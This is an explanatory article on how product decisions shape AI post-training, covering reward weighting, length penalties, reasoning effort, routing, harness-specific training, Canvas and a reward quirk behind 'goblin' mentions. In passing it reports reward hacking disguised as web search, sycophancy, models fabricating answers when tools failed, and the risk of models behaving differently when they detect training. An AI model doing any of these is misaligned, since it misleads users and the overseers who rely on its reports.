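# How product teams shape the training of AI models: product requirements, user feedback and A/B tests

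## How an AI assistant is updated and where product teams come in

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude consists of a language model and a product around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to generate text in small fragments called tokens. The product is everything else a person deals with, including the chat window or coding tool, the menus and the wait for an answer. Companies revise both all the time. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept the same name in the menu as it updated the model. Within a year it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

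Within a company, product teams and post-training teams share this work. Product teams are responsible for what users see, how fast it arrives and whether people come back, which they track as retention, the share of users who return after a set time. Post-training teams are responsible for how the model behaves. Post-training is all the training after a model has learned to predict text, and it turns the model into an assistant with particular skills and manners. These teams choose the data, rewards and training runs. Personality concerns both groups. At OpenAI, a separate Model Behavior team of roughly 14 researchers shaped it until August 2025, when OpenAI told staff in a memo that the team was joining the larger Post Training group, according to *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*, a TechCrunch story reposted by Ammon News.

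Product teams bring their requests to post-training because it is the last training stage before release and the quickest and cheapest one in which to try something new. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives image understanding and tool use as examples of product questions that became training questions. When a feature works in post-training, developers move it into earlier training stages too.

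Outsiders know all this only from company posts, a few papers and press reports. The companies decide what to publish, and they wrote two of the most informative posts because an update went wrong. Lambert notes that as of mid-2026 the public literature had barely explored how labs train a model's character, or what trade-offs that training involves.

### From base model to release

OpenAI's May 2025 post is probably the most complete public account of a single update. The company wrote it after an April update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it gave users the answers they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

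Developers start with a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. They first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses, some written by people and some generated by existing models. If the examples are brief and friendly, the model learns that style along with the content.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces responses, something scores each one, and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, which is a single answer for a simple question but can be hundreds of actions for a coding agent. Training data is on-policy when it comes from the model version being trained, rather than from an older version or a different model.

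A reward signal is any source of the scores, such as a test result, a grader's rating or a user's click. People cannot rate every rollout, so the standard recipe includes a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people would score a response. Its predictions are then used as scores. OpenAI uses many signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec. The Model Spec is OpenAI's behaviour specification, a company's written statement of how its model should act. Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude.

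The weighting of the signals matters as much as the signals themselves. OpenAI did not disclose its weights or how it combines the scores, but the simplest way is a weighted sum:

total reward = (weight₁ × correctness) + (weight₂ × user approval)

In an invented example, a careful answer scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the careful answer scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.66. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.64. Training now pushes the model toward flattering answers, even though neither signal has changed. A product team that adds a new signal therefore also reduces the relative influence of every existing one.

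Every signal is also an imperfect measure, and RL can train a model to exploit its flaws. This is called reward hacking, where the model raises its score in a way that doesn't serve the score's purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 did this by using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search.

An update usually combines the work of many teams. OpenAI tests small changes to the training process separately and then merges them into one candidate model. Yann Dubois, who co-leads the company's Post-training Frontiers team, described the merging in a 2026 interview that The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. Some teams work on particular uses such as coding. Dubois's own team handles abilities that matter for every use, such as following instructions and judging how long to think, and it also decides what goes into the final training run. Dubois said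 that perhaps half the teams get their improvements into one release, and the others catch up in the next. A change that looks good on its own can have a different effect when combined with others, and only tests of the merged model can show this.

The candidate then goes through review. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed prompts or tasks without live users, cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Internal experts also spend long sessions talking to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". In the blog commentary *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) took this as more evidence that the whole industry runs on vibes. That description is fair, but a person in a long conversation can notice things that no one has yet written a test for.

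In May 2025, the OpenAI safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users trying to get something harmful from a model. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It measured invented facts and deception too, but mainly to track progress over time. Models that might count as frontier models were also checked for severe dangers, such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and went through red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

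The last step before release is a small A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers users choose, and usage patterns. If the results are good, the company releases the model to everyone.

User approval can thus enter the process twice, first as a reward during training and again as evidence for release. If approval is misleading in the same way both times, the A/B test will tend to confirm the mistake. To address this, OpenAI promised to treat deception and problems with personality or reliability as possible grounds for stopping a launch even when A/B results looked good, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try a model early in some cases, and explain its updates better. Its *Model Release Notes* have become more specific over time. In August 2024, the company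 reported that users tended to prefer a new GPT-4o but that it could not say exactly how the responses differed. By March 2026, it was naming phrases it had trained the model to use less often, such as "You'll never believe…".

The nearest thing to a newer account is OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which adds a step to the review and leaves the other steps unchanged. Researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last answer, have the candidate model write a new one, and search the results for bad behaviour. Before GPT-5.4 Thinking came out, they recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across several GPT-5-series releases, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be estimated as about 15 or about 7. Occasional errors were far larger, and the method cannot measure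 behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It generates only one reply per conversation, and no live user reads that reply, so it can estimate how often a model will misbehave, but companies still need A/B tests to find out whether people will like the model or come back.

### Four places where a product decision can act

Retraining the model, which changes its weights, is only one way to change what users get. A product team can also change the system prompt, settings such as how long the model thinks, or the interface.

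**The weights** are the slowest to change. Dubois said the cycle takes from days to months, with post-training at the fast end. A company that has kept the previous version can return to it quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to move all GPT-4o traffic back to the earlier model. Companies sometimes keep old weights running as a courtesy. When GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default in May 2026, paying users could stay with its predecessor for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

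Removing a single trait while keeping everything else is much harder. OpenAI's models had started mentioning goblins oddly often, which the company traced in part to a reward signal. It removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI relied on a written instruction to the model in its coding product, Codex.

Such instructions go in the **system prompt**, which is text that the company or developer places before the user's conversation. It changes the model's behaviour without retraining, and a company can edit it in hours. OpenAI first addressed GPT-4o's sycophancy with a new system prompt late on a Sunday night, before the rollback had begun. In January 2026, OpenAI also changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational.

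**Settings** control how the company runs a model it already has. One is reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works through a problem before it answers. More thinking takes longer and generally gives better answers, with diminishing returns. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, an April 2026 post about its coding tool, the company calibrates a range of effort levels for each model, then sets one as the default in the product layer.

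Another setting is routing, the choice of which model handles a message. GPT-5 launched in 2025 with a router that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the router raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent. In December 2025 OpenAI removed it for users on the free and cheapest paid plans, saying they preferred ordinary chat. As a result, their conversations were no longer automatically moved to better-suited models when they showed signs of distress, though OpenAI pointed to better safety scores for its newer fast model. The router is only partly a setting, because it is also trained. Its training signals include how often users switch models and which responses they prefer, according to the GPT-5 system card.

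**The interface** covers buttons, menus, notices and the display of the model's work. Much of this belongs to the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its commands and shows its work to the user. Changes ship like any other software update and can be undone in the next version. They can also affect how well the model works. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it discard reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive even though its weights had not changed.

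How fast a company can reverse a change depends less on where the change was made than on how soon someone notices the problem. Anthropic fixed that bug on April 10, after taking more than a week to find the cause, because an unrelated change to how Claude's thinking was displayed had hidden the bug in most sessions. In January 2026 OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's Light and Standard thinking times because users preferred faster responses. It also cut the longer Extended time by accident, and restored it 25 days later. Changing a setting back takes minutes, but users and staff first have to work out that the assistant has become slightly worse and that the bad answers aren't just chance.

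### "Answers should be shorter"

A product manager who makes this request might want less to read, less waiting or a lower bill, and each of the four places serves those aims differently. Anthropic faced this problem in spring 2026, when it was preparing Claude Code for its model Opus 4.7. The model was wordy, which helped it on hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic tackled this through training, the system prompt and the way the product displays the model's thinking.

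The post-training team can change the weights to make answers shorter, by picking shorter examples for SFT or adding a reward for brevity. Answers then get shorter wherever the model is used, including in outside developers' software, which calls the model through the API. OpenAI's May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, brought fewer overlong and bullet-heavy answers to both ChatGPT and the API. But training can also change behavior that nobody meant to change. In June 2025 OpenAI released a version of its small reasoning model o4-mini that was supposed to improve the length of responses, and withdrew it in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI did not explain how the change in length was connected to the flags.

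An instruction in the system prompt is easier to try. Anthropic told Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls (its requests to run a command or open a file) and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, and the instruction went out with Opus 4.7 on April 16. Users were already complaining about Claude Code for other reasons, so engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. The drop probably occurred because a model does some of its reasoning in the text between actions, so a word limit there also cuts reasoning. Customers who used the model directly through the API were not affected, because the instruction was only in Anthropic's own products.

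Lowering reasoning effort mostly shortens the work a model does before it answers. This suits a manager who wants to reduce the wait, but the visible answer may be just as long. On March 4, Anthropic cut Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because some users waited so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence with much less delay. Users found the tool less intelligent and said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

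The interface can make an answer look shorter without changing what the model writes, for example by hiding the reasoning behind a button. This doesn't reduce the model's ability, but it doesn't save computing time either. The interface can also let users choose the effort level. Anthropic tried this during the weeks of medium effort, with notices at startup and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium.

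## Training for speed, cost and tool use

A request for faster or cheaper answers has to become a number before it can affect training. More tokens generally mean a longer wait and a bigger bill, so developers can count the tokens in each rollout and subtract a charge for them:

reward = task success − λ × tokens used

*Length Value Model* (2026) lists this as a common form of length penalty. λ (lambda) sets how heavily tokens are weighted relative to success.

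Take an invented coding model that can handle a task in two ways. Method A reads widely and runs tests before it edits anything. It succeeds 90 percent of the time and uses 20,000 tokens. Method B edits the likeliest file straight away, and succeeds 80 percent of the time with 8,000 tokens. If λ is the charge per thousand tokens, the average rewards are:

A: 0.90 − 20λ

B: 0.80 − 8λ

The two methods score equally when λ is about 0.0083. When λ is 0.005, the careful method (A) scores 0.80 and the quick method (B) scores 0.76, so training makes careful work more common. When λ is 0.01, B scores 0.72 and A scores 0.70, so the model learns the quick method and fails on 20 percent of tasks instead of 10. A product team that asked only for speed has also chosen that failure rate, even if no one calculated it.

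If a company considered only money, it could set λ to the price of a thousand tokens divided by the value of a solved task. Cursor, whose code editor has a built-in AI agent, charges $2.50 per million output tokens for its model Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At that price, method A's extra 12,000 tokens cost three cents and solve one more task in ten, so B is better only if a solved task is worth less than 30 cents. Most programming tasks are worth far more, so waiting time is a better reason to choose B. Cursor charges $15 per million output tokens for a faster mode, six times the normal price, so it evidently expects some programmers to pay a lot to wait less.

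When customers pay a flat monthly subscription, the company pays for extra tokens, while failed tasks hurt the customer. A company that looked only at its own costs would therefore choose a higher λ than its customers would.

The simple formula can also teach a model to give up on hard problems. Suppose the model fixes a hard bug only 10 percent of the time and uses 20,000 tokens per attempt. With λ at 0.01, trying earns an average reward of 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, while giving up at once earns about zero.

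### Formulas that go easier on hard tasks

One fix is to charge only for successful attempts. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, does this and also gives the agent a free allowance of N tokens. A successful attempt that uses n tokens earns:

reward = 1 if n ≤ N

reward = 1 − α × ln(n/N) if n > N

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Failed attempts get a reward of zero at any length, so the model gains nothing by giving up early. Because the penalty is logarithmic, each doubling of length beyond the allowance lowers the reward by the same amount. With α at 0.1, going from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens lowers it by about 0.07, and so does going from 20,000 to 40,000.

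Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, instead compare each correct answer with other correct answers to the same question:

reward for a correct answer = 1 − α × σ((length − average length) / standard deviation)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2, a correct answer of average length scores 0.90, one that is a standard deviation longer scores about 0.85, and one that is a standard deviation shorter scores about 0.95. A long answer to a hard problem therefore loses little if the other correct answers are long too. Wrong answers score zero, and since α is always below 1, any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one. A developer can train a family of models, from thorough to terse, by changing α.

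Cursor uses a curve. In the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the penalty is:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The input x measures the total effort in a rollout. It is a weighted sum of the tokens in the model's thinking, tool calls and final message, the tokens that the tools return, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The constants k and q set how sharply the curve bends. For instance, if k is 1 and q is 0.5, the penalty is 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1). The first 3 units of effort then add 2 to the penalty, as do the 21 units between 99 and 120. Cursor reasons that people notice each extra step more on a quick job than on one that takes hundreds of tool calls. Because x counts more than tokens, the model can also lower the penalty by doing several things at once, and Composer 2 learned to make tool calls in parallel.

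A mild penalty can still have a strong effect because of how RL compares rollouts. A common method takes several attempts at the same task, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. If one of two attempts succeeds with a reward of 1 and the other fails with 0, they score +1 and −1. If both succeed but one is slightly longer, they might earn 0.99 and 0.97, which also become +1 and −1, so the longer attempt gets the same score as a failed one.

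Cursor left out the division for this reason. *FrogNano* avoided the problem differently. Before applying the length penalty, it dropped any group of attempts that all succeeded or all failed, so length affects training only on tasks that the model sometimes fails. A product team that asks for a "small" preference, for brevity or anything else, needs to know which method the training team uses.

### What shorter reasoning costs

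Models trained with no limit on length can waste a lot of tokens. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-weight model's answers kept getting longer during training, even on simple questions it already got right at the first attempt. Doubling the maximum length from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made the average answer nearly twice as long but barely raised the reward.

But a tight limit on reasoning length lowers accuracy. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports on models trained to reason in writing before making a decision. With no length penalty, accuracy on one test was 61.7 percent, but about a third of the reasoning traces were unfinished at the cutoff of 4,096 tokens. A budget of 3,072 tokens reduced the unfinished share to about a tenth. A budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning and lowered accuracy to 52.9 percent.

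Other researchers have shortened answers far more without losing accuracy. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a crude penalty, giving zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. Like Arora and Zanette, they tested a model with 7 billion weights on MATH (competition mathematics problems) and AIME 2024 (a hard mathematics competition for strong school students). Arora and Zanette also used GSM8K (school word problems). Liu and colleagues also trained Nemotron, an 8-billion-weight model that was already better at mathematics.

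| Study and model | Test | Change in length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, 7B | GSM8K | about 50% shorter | about the same |
| Arora and Zanette, 7B | MATH | 30% shorter | 1% lower |
| Arora and Zanette, 7B | AIME 2024 | 16% shorter | slightly higher |
| Liu and colleagues, 7B | AIME 2024 | 76% shorter | 55.4% to 55.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, Nemotron 8B | AIME 2024 | 61% shorter | 66.4% to 63.5% |

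Most of the reduction in the 7B model's reasoning probably came from shortening unsuccessful attempts. On AIME, the average wrong answer shrank from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and the average correct one from 245 to 108. The time to produce one answer fell from 93 seconds to 24. Nemotron lost accuracy, which Liu and colleagues blamed on public training problems that were too easy for such a strong model. They restored the accuracy by applying only the largest weight changes from training to the original model, and AIME answers were still about half as long as before.

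The crude rule had a bad reputation because it had reduced accuracy in earlier studies. *ExpThink* (2026) reports that when correct but wordy answers earned zero reward, the same as wrong ones, a 1.5-billion-weight model learned to write very short answers that were mostly wrong, and its AIME accuracy fell to 7.9 percent. When correct but wordy answers earned a reward of 0.5, accuracy was 28.8 percent. Raising that reward to 0.7 added another 2 to 7 percentage points on most tests but made answers over 50 percent longer.

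Liu and colleagues argue that poor training methods caused the earlier losses, and accuracy recovered after they made three changes. At the start of their training, the model scored zero on all 16 attempts at nearly half the questions, so it could learn nothing from them. They dropped those questions, along with any that the model always got right. They also made the comparison between attempts more stable, and changed a setting that had stopped the model from learning to use words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of thought.

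They then tried several more elaborate penalties. None gave answers that were both shorter and more accurate than the best results so far, and each moved the model to a different point on the same trade-off curve between length and accuracy. This is the most useful finding for a product team, because it means that better engineering can make a badly tuned model faster without making it less accurate, but after that someone has to choose between speed and accuracy.

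The loss in accuracy tends to occur on hard problems, and an average can hide it. Liu and colleagues also trained a version with a limit of 2,000 tokens on questions that the model got right at least half the time. Average length across five tests fell from 2,405 to 2,167 tokens. Accuracy barely changed on most of the tests but dropped from 55.6 to 53.9 percent on AIME. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed penalty for every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on AIME. Developers can reduce the problem by making the penalty smaller for harder questions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method in which the model attempts each question several times and the penalty is larger if most attempts succeed.

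Most of these results come from small models solving problems with one checkable answer. A maths answer is just as correct without an explanation, but a user who asks for medical or legal information may need an explanation to judge whether to trust the answer. If the reward checks only the final answer, training could remove the explanation.

Developers can also reduce the wait by making each token faster to generate. Composer 2 has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor also sped up generation by training extra layers that predict several tokens ahead for the main model to check. In Cursor's tests, Composer 2's rollouts were about as long as those of other models but cost much less. Cursor had also advertised the first Composer as "4x faster than similarly intelligent models" in the announcement that Willison quoted.

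### Effort settings and routing

A length penalty builds one trade-off into the weights for every user, while adjustable reasoning effort lets the same model offer several. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists six levels for GPT-5.6, from "none" to "max", and advises developers to test their current level against the one below. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for effort and free users a Think button. For subscribers, the same model produces both instant and slower answers, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

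The best effort level depends on the model. On AutomationBench, a test of office work across 47 software tools, GPT-6 Sol at its second-highest effort level beat the more expensive GPT-6 Astra at low effort, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). The smaller GPT-6 Luna, at higher effort, matched the factual accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol at about one-hundredth of the cost. A product team that wants to save money may do better with a small model at higher effort than with a large one at low effort.

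The default setting matters more than the range of choices because many people never change it, as Anthropic found when Claude Code defaulted to medium effort for several weeks. Medium effort was faster and let subscribers do more before they reached their usage limits. Anthropic has since reversed the change and set the default to "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and "high" for its other models. It now plans to put any change that might reduce intelligence through a trial period and then release it gradually.

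OpenAI says it adjusts ChatGPT's default thinking time through ongoing experiments. After the cuts of January 2026, it made another small cut to the Standard setting on February 3. Such experiments probably favour speed, because a user notices a five-second saving immediately but may not discover a mistake in the answer until the next day, if at all.

A router chooses the model instead of the user. The GPT-5 router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on users' model switches, their preferences, and whether answers were correct. For example, if people often switch from the fast model to the reasoning model on tax questions, the router can learn to send such questions to the reasoning model. But someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch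 and may rate it highly. Only the correctness signal can catch such errors, and correctness is hard to measure in ordinary conversation.

The router was unpopular from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and critics blamed the router for the disappointing launch. OpenAI partially removed the router that December, attributing the change to users' preference for ordinary chat. Gizmodo attributed it to cost-cutting in its headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Both explanations could be true, since the fast model was also the cheap one. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI let users turn automatic switching on or off.

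### Training inside the product's own harness

Speed and cost also depend on how well a model uses its tools, because every failed tool call means another turn. A tool call is text in an exact format that the harness reads and carries out. To change a file, one harness might require the old text and its replacement, and another a list of changed lines. A model trained on only one of these formats will make more mistakes with the other. Companies that sell coding agents therefore have good reason to train them with the tools used in the product.

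Cursor did this with Composer 2. It began with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained it further on code, and then used RL on simulated programming sessions. The model had the same kinds of tools as it has in the product to read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the training focused on closely imitating the real Cursor environment.

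Each rollout runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a full set of programming tools and a browser. Cursor can start more than 500 of these machines per second in each of its computing clusters, and it can save one partway through a task and copy it. The same system runs the cloud agents Cursor sells. Some tools, such as searching code by meaning, depend on Cursor's servers, so it keeps a separate copy of its production backend for training. It tests versions of the model on fixed copies of the production backend and the Cursor app, so that the model behaves as it would for customers.

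Training tasks also need to be realistic. Cursor built a test, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions, partly because public tests looked so different from real work. The typical request in CursorBench is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests that Cursor examined. The typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks. A model that trains only on long, precise instructions gets little practice at interpreting short, vague requests.

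Cursor also added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor use of the product's features, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The model developed some unplanned habits, such as writing long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using no tool except the terminal. Cursor added more rewards during training to correct such habits. It did not explain why the model wrote the comments, but the length penalty may have contributed. If it penalizes a thinking token more than a token in a tool call, the model can reduce the penalty by moving its reasoning into the code it writes.

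Training can turn a feature of the harness into a skill of the model. Long programming sessions exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so a harness has to summarise earlier work. Cursor trained Composer 2 to write these summaries itself. It applied the final reward to every token in the session, including the summaries, so a summary that left out something important tended to lower the score. The resulting summaries led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than those from a model that was prompted to summarise but not trained to.

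OpenAI has taken a similar path with the models for Codex, its coding agent. In September 2025 it introduced GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 optimised for coding in Codex, and recommended it only for "Codex, or Codex-like environments". Two months later it introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which could keep working through long projects by compressing its earlier work. In February 2026 OpenAI merged the training of its coding and general models in GPT-5.3-Codex, but it has since returned to separate versions for different products. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that it tuned for everyday chat in August is available only in chat, and Codex uses a different version.

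### What happens in a different harness

A model trained for one harness may do worse in another. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* offers some evidence. Cursor ran other companies' models in its own harness and listed the results beside those companies' published scores. Terminal-Bench, the second test in the table, consists of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands.

| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual: Cursor's harness | SWE-bench Multilingual: developer's score | Terminal-Bench: Cursor's harness | Terminal-Bench: developer's score |
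|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.3 | – | 60.5 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 74.8 | – | 64.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8 | – | 66.5 | 75.1 |
| GLM-5 | 66.9 | 73.3 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 47.3 | 50.8 |

GPT-5.3 Codex lost 12.5 points in Cursor's harness, and GPT-5.4, which incorporates its coding abilities, lost 8.6. The more general GPT-5.2 lost only 1.7. These results fit the idea that training a model for Codex makes it more dependent on Codex, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI's safety filters refused three tasks for GPT-5.3 Codex and five for GPT-5.4, and Cursor counted these refusals as failures. The companies may also have used different instructions or effort levels. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, even did better in Cursor's harness on Terminal-Bench.

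On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7 in Cursor's harness, 8.6 points above Kimi K2.5, the model it started from. But Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 in its own tests, so some of Composer 2's improvement may have come from getting used to Cursor's tools. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scored 61.7, well above both figures for Kimi K2.5 on that test, so it clearly became better at programming too.

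This dependence may not matter much to a company that sells the model and harness together. It matters more to customers who use the model through the API with their own tools, and to the company when it wants to redesign a tool the model has learned to rely on. Cursor varies the tools a little during training. It removes some in certain environments to make the model easier to steer, and it sometimes checks tool calls more strictly than the product does, to encourage precision.

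### When the simulation differs from real use

If simulated tools always work in training, the model never learns what to do when a tool fails. OpenAI found that earlier reasoning models often made up an answer when a browsing tool was unreliable. While training GPT-5's reasoning model, the company disabled tools or made them return errors, and rewarded the model for reporting that it could not finish. In tests with broken browsing tools, 11 percent of the new model's responses were deceptive, compared with 61 percent for the older model o3. In tests that asked about a missing image, the figures were 9 percent for the new model and 87 percent for o3.

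A harder problem arises if a model can tell a simulation from real use, because it could then learn different habits for each. Good behaviour in training would then be weak evidence of how the model treats customers. A clue as small as an unusual network setting might be enough. Cursor, for example, has to control internet access during training, and it routes the traffic in a way that programs inside the virtual machine don't have to account for. It did this to make the environment more realistic, but the change also removes a clue the model could use.

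Realistic tests can't fully rule this problem out. CursorBench runs on the same virtual machines used in training, so it would miss bad behavior that appeared only on customers' own computers. Cursor can look for such behavior in real sessions, which it has also used to train Composer.

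## Training for interface features and personality

Ordinary chat features need this kind of training as much as coding tools do. If a company adds a window that the model can open by itself, someone has to decide which requests need one, and then the model has to learn when to open it. A personality that users pick from a menu requires similar decisions, but a correct answer is much harder to define.

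### Teaching ChatGPT to use an editor

In October 2024 OpenAI launched Canvas, a window beside the chat where a user and ChatGPT can work on the same essay or program. The user can type into the document, highlight a passage and ask for a change, or press a button to shorten the text or fix bugs. Canvas was the first major change to ChatGPT's appearance since its launch two years earlier.

OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) lists five behaviours that the research team trained into GPT-4o: opening the canvas, writing different kinds of content in it, editing part of a document, rewriting all of it, and commenting on passages. The team measured progress with more than 20 automated tests.

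Deciding when to open the canvas was a key difficulty. It should open when a user asks for a blog post about the history of coffee beans, but not when a user asks for help with a new dinner recipe, even though someone might want to edit a recipe too. Language alone doesn't determine which requests should open it, so this is a product decision. The model learns it from examples of requests that should open the canvas and requests that shouldn't.

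The model will still make mistakes, and someone has to choose which kind it should make more often. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 messages call for the canvas. One version of the model opens it for 40 of them and for 5 percent of the other 950, which makes about 48 unwanted windows. A second version opens it for 45 of the 50 and for 10 percent of the rest, which makes 95 unwanted windows. The second version helps five more people who wanted an editor but interrupts nearly 50 more who didn't.

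OpenAI trained the model to open the canvas readily for writing, accepting more unwanted windows, but made it reluctant to do so for code, to avoid disrupting its "power users". In OpenAI's tests, the trained model triggered the canvas correctly in 83 percent of writing tasks and 94 percent of coding tasks. The difference in policy is reasonable, since a programmer with a settled routine has more to lose from an interruption. But OpenAI also had a new feature to show people, which gave it a reason to prefer too many windows to too few, whether or not users did.

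The choice between editing and rewriting followed a simpler rule. If the user highlighted some text, the model learned to change only that text. Otherwise, it leaned towards rewriting the whole document. As a result, someone who asked for a small change without highlighting anything was more likely to get a full rewrite, including of sentences they had been happy with.

Canvas was new, so OpenAI had no record of people using it well and made the training data with other models instead. One method was distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, in this case the reasoning model o1-preview. OpenAI says this let it improve writing quality and teach new kinds of interaction quickly, without data written by people. Speed matters because a design can change every week before launch, and a company can regenerate synthetic examples much faster than it can hire people to write new ones.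 The drawback is that a model trained this way can also pick up the other model's habits.

OpenAI compared the trained model with a GPT-4o that had not been trained to use the canvas but had detailed written instructions for it. This tested two ways a product team can change a model's behavior, through its weights and through its prompt. The trained model did 18 percent better on targeted edits. OpenAI used human evaluators to assess comments because software is poor at judging their quality. The evaluators rated the trained model's comments 30 percent higher for accuracy and 16 percent higher for quality.

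These margins depend on how good the written instructions were. OpenAI acknowledged that its baseline was very sensitive to the prompt, though it suggested a different prompt might only have produced different mistakes. Today's models follow instructions far better than GPT-4o did in 2024, so a team adding a similar window now might get most of the behavior it wants with a prompt.

Users can also decide for themselves whether to use canvas. From the start they could write "use canvas" in a message, and a later OpenAI help page, *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT*, describes a menu option and a typed command. A control like this takes a second to use and makes a wrong guess by the model much less annoying.

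### The Nerdy personality and the goblins

ChatGPT's personality menu is a newer feature. OpenAI published an account of its training in April 2026 because it had gone wrong in an odd way. When a user selected the "Nerdy" option, ChatGPT received a system prompt describing an enthusiastic, playful mentor who "must undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also used a reward signal in RL to encourage the style, so the personality came from both the prompt and the weights.

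OpenAI first saw signs of the problem in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was too familiar with them, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Both words were still rare, so OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

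The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and a second analysis looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Responses with that personality therefore had about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as responses without it.

This figure alone doesn't show that training was responsible, because the prompt asks for playful language and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than other people do. OpenAI therefore used Codex to compare the rewards for RL responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for responses to the same task that contained neither. Comparing responses to the same task removes the effect of the subject.

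The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to responses with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited. If creatures had no effect on the reward, the figure should have been around half. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it checked, but the smallest number that can give 76.2 percent is 21, with creatures scoring higher in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce a share at least that high about once in 75 tries, and more datasets would make it even less likely.

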